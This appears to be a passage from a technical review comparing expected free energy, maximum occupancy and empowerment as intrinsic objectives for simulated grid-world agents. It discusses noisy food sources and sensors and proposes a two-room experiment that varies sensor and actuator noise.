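A small calculation shows how an expected free energy agent might behave differently. Suppose the ice sends a step in each of the three wrong directions 10% of the time, as in the earlier robot example, and the agent sees its position perfectly. A step on the ice then has an epistemic value of 0.94 nats. If one of the wrong directions leads into lava, and the agent prefers any other cell a million times as strongly as lava, the 10% risk lowers the step's value by 1.38 nats, which outweighs the epistemic value. The agent would avoid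 ice beside lava, where the information-gain agent died, but it would walk about on ice everywhere else, which an empowerment agent would not do. Its attraction to the safe ice would not fade with practice, because practice does not make the next slip predictable. Mantiuk and colleagues could test this by adding this agent to their grid.

### The maximum occupancy principle

The second comparison includes a newer objective. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should try to keep its future as varied as possible. Under this *maximum occupancy principle*, it maximises

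$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The first entropy is the randomness of the agent's choices, and the second is the randomness of their outcomes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts the future.

The agent gets no reward for food or for staying alive. A dead agent has only one action left, so it collects no more entropy. With five actions, a live agent can collect at most $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, per step, for a discounted total of about 161 nats when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The agent seeks food because starving would cost it the entropy it could still collect. When its energy is high it moves almost at random, and when its energy is low it heads for the food almost deterministically.

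The sign of $\beta$ determines whether transition noise raises or lowers the agent's reward. On the ice described above, a robot that picks its four moves at random earns 2 bits per step if $\beta$ is 0, 3.36 bits if it is 1, and 0.64 bits if it is −1. The last figure equals the robot's empowerment there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the objective with a negative $\beta$ approximates empowerment.

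They tested the positive side of this range. In a grid of four rooms, they made one room noisy, where the agent jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. The agent spent more time there as $\beta$ increased and less as $\gamma$ increased, because a far-sighted agent has to be able to reach its food. The agent also balanced a pole on a moving cart whose controls failed with probability $\eta$ on the right half of the track. With $\beta=0$ the agent avoided that half more as failures became more frequent. With $\beta=1$ it was drawn to that half, most strongly at an intermediate failure rate. They call this a form of stochastic resonance, but part of the effect arises because a control that either works or fails has the most entropy when it fails half the time and none when it always fails.

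An agent of this kind is no better at seeking knowledge, because the entropy of a choice does not depend on whether the choice teaches the agent anything. Viteri and colleagues study a five-state world in which one action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. They prove that, among policies that depend only on the current state, every optimal maximum-occupancy agent with equal weights takes that action only a third of the time.

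### Two unreliable sources of food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) compares maximum occupancy, active inference and empowerment in the same 5-by-5 grid, which has a food source in each of two opposite corners. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and its moves always succeed. It can hold at most 30 units of energy. Each step uses one unit, finding food adds 15, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero.

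A full food source empties with probability 0.2 at each step, and an empty one refills with the same probability. The agent has a sensor for each source, which is exact when the agent stands on that source and reads full or empty at random, with equal probability, everywhere else. Once the agent leaves a source, its belief about that source moves 40% of the way back to even odds at every step, so after the eight moves to the other corner it knows practically nothing about the first source.

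All three agents already knew these rules. Each agent's state consisted of its position, its energy and its belief about each source. Beliefs were rounded to steps of 0.1, so there were fewer than 100,000 possible states. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote could therefore compute the best behaviour in every state for maximum occupancy and expected free energy. The active inference agent preferred all combinations of position and energy equally, except those with zero energy. The maximum-occupancy agent had $\beta=0$, so it valued only the variety of its own actions.

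The maximum-occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the sources. The active inference agent chose one source and stayed close to it. The empowerment agent also went to a source and explored only the cells nearby.

#### Trading exploration for survival

The active inference agent's behaviour depends on a number $d$, the *inverse temperature*, which sets how strictly it follows its scores. It takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-d\,G(a)}$. If one of two actions scores 1 nat better than the other, the agent picks it 62% of the time when $d$ is 0.5, 73% when $d$ is 1 and almost always when $d$ is 10.

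At $d=0.5$ the agent lived for 539 steps on average and typically visited 22 or 23 of the 25 cells. At $d=10$ it lived for 4,883 steps, typically saw only 6 cells, and spent 99.8% of its time standing on a single source. The change came early in this range, with half of the agents reaching the second source at $d=1.6$ and only 5% at $d=2.5$. Staying put is safe because an agent with full energy starves only if its source remains empty for 30 steps in a row, and fewer than one empty spell in 600 lasts that long.

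A fair comparison with maximum occupancy has to account for this trade-off. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the two agents at $d=0.8$, where the agents' choices were about equally random and they survived about equally long.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, $d=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time standing on a source (%) | 26 | 41 |
| Time two or more steps from a source (%) | 42 | 22 |

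No other value of $d$ gave the active inference agent as many trips. Both agents choose partly at random, but only the maximum-occupancy agent counts future randomness as a gain, so it places more value on locations where it can wander later. The active inference agent averages its future scores over its own random choices but adds nothing for the randomness itself. The generalised free energy described earlier does include a term for this randomness, and an agent that minimised it might behave more like the maximum-occupancy agent, but the study did not include one.

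The amount of exploration at low $d$ also depends on the penalty for death. If the agent gives zero energy a preferred probability of one in a million, consistency requires a penalty of 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 instead, which corresponds to a preferred probability of 0.37. They explain that with a penalty of zero the agent was drawn to starvation at low $d$, and that with 1,382 it lived far longer but moved almost deterministically once its energy was low. With 100, it both survived and explored. This choice hardly affects the results at high $d$, but the match at $d=0.8$ depends on it. The maximum-occupancy agent needed no death penalty, although its designers still had to choose $\gamma$ and set $\beta$ to zero.

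#### Why the active inference agent stays

Food, accurate sensing and randomness all occur in the same two corners of this grid, so the experiment can't show which of them keeps the agent there. The effects of sensing and randomness can be estimated from the formula. On a source, one of the two sensors is exact, which lowers the ambiguity by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, at every step. Because the food is unreliable, an agent that stays on a source also doesn't know whether its energy will go up or down next, and with flat preferences this uncertainty lowers the risk term by 0.50 nats. Expected free energy is therefore about 1.19 nats higher for each step away from both sources, before hunger is counted.

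To cross the grid, the agent must pass through seven cells without food, for a penalty of about 8.4 nats. It gains only 0.19 nats on arrival, because it is less sure what it will find there than it would have been at home. The noise in the food supply is therefore one more reason to stay, which perfectly reliable food would remove. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that an active inference agent would explore widely in a richer world with uncertainty in many places. That is plausible, since this grid has only two places where the agent can resolve uncertainty.

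The empowerment agent is limited in a different way because it looks only five steps ahead. The sources are eight moves apart, so an agent at one source cannot take the other into account. Looking ten steps ahead would mean comparing nearly 10 million action sequences for every situation instead of 3,125, which the researchers judged to be too much computation. The agent probably settles by the food because its energy level counts as part of the outcome, and only food lets it change that level. Position alone would not keep it there, since it can reach all 25 cells in five steps from the centre but only 19 from a corner.

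Movement in this grid is deterministic and the sensors never vary, so none of the three agents had to react to a change in noise. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also ran a second version in which food could run out at a different rate while the agent was standing on it, but with the parameter values they print, the two rates are equal, so the versions are identical. They report that the results stay qualitatively the same for other values of the energy and refill settings.

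### Earlier comparisons without noise

The same research group had already compared the three objectives in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023). In a grid world and a pole-on-cart task, both fully visible to the agent, empowerment and free energy agents kept to a small set of states and actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) give a fuller comparison. In their four-room grid, the empowerment agent alternated between the middle of a room and the food, and the active inference agent settled at the food as soon as its preferences favoured food even slightly.

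Those worlds were deterministic, which largely determined the result. If every action has one certain outcome and the agent sees everything, the ambiguity and the entropy of the predicted states are both zero, so expected free energy depends only on how much the agent likes the state it will reach. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the agent then behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. They tested only the maximum-occupancy agent in the noisy room and with failing cart controls, which would have restored the missing terms.

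### The missing experiment

A direct test would put all the objectives into one world and vary sensor noise and actuator noise separately. Existing comparisons come close to this. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment and maximum occupancy, in the same artificially generated environments. Expected free energy was not one of the six. In a 2024 talk about this work, Zhou reported that each reward's performance depended heavily on the structure of the environment and that a combination of novelty and information gain always came close to the best. Viteri and colleagues worked out the best behaviour for several rewards in one world with a random display, but that world has no sensor or actuator noise. They examined maximum occupancy in a separate world.

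The world could be as small as two rooms, each with a lamp and a switch. The agent chooses between the rooms, and walking from one to the other always works. In one room the switch always works and the agent always sees the lamp correctly. In the other, actuator noise makes the lamp do the opposite of what the agent commands with probability $\varepsilon$, and sensor noise makes the agent misread the lamp with probability $\delta$. The experimenter can set $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ independently to 0, 10, 25 or 50%. The only hidden state is whether each lamp is on, so the researcher can compute every objective exactly.

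The informative settings are those where two objectives must disagree. Suppose one room has a noisy switch ($\varepsilon$ = 10%) and perfect sight, and another has a perfect switch and noisy sight ($\delta$ = 10%). The rooms differ in the same way as the slipping and blurry carts. Empowerment is equal in both, but the epistemic value of a command is 0.47 bits with the noisy switch and zero with the noisy sight. An empowerment agent should therefore be indifferent between the rooms, while an active inference agent with flat preferences over what it sees should choose the one with the noisy switch. If the two agents behaved alike, either the calculation or the implementation would be wrong.

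A third setting would test the distinction Hou and colleagues draw between noise that is already there and noise that the agent triggers. A lamp that flickers by itself is the first kind, and a switch with an $\varepsilon$ of 50% is the second, because the lamp changes only when the agent touches the switch. The experimenter would keep food out of the rooms at first and later place it in each room in turn, so that food and good sensing coincide in only some runs.

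Several details would decide whether the results meant anything:

- Every agent would first run with the true odds and then with odds that it had to learn. A difference in the first run comes from the objective, and one that appears only in the second comes from how the agent learns.
- Active inference agents would need stated preferences, some over what the agent sees and some over the true state of the lamp, and the same price for any bad outcome throughout.
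- All agents would look equally far ahead. In a world this small, empowerment over eight or ten steps is affordable, both for fixed plans and for plans that react.
- Each agent would run at several inverse temperatures, as in the study of the two food sources, since a nearly random agent and a strict one can rank the same two rooms alike and still spend their time very differently.
- The main measure would be the share of time in the noisy room at each noise level, because the agents' own scores are not comparable with one another.

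*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) adds the requirement that one agent succeed in two environments with identical settings. Both are 10-by-10 grids with episodes of 100 steps. In the first, the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random, which suits agents that minimise surprise and distracts agents that seek prediction error. In the second, it has to find the exit of a static maze, where an agent can minimise surprise by standing still. The same rule would suit the two rooms, because a researcher who is allowed to retune an agent for each kind of noise can make almost any objective look robust.
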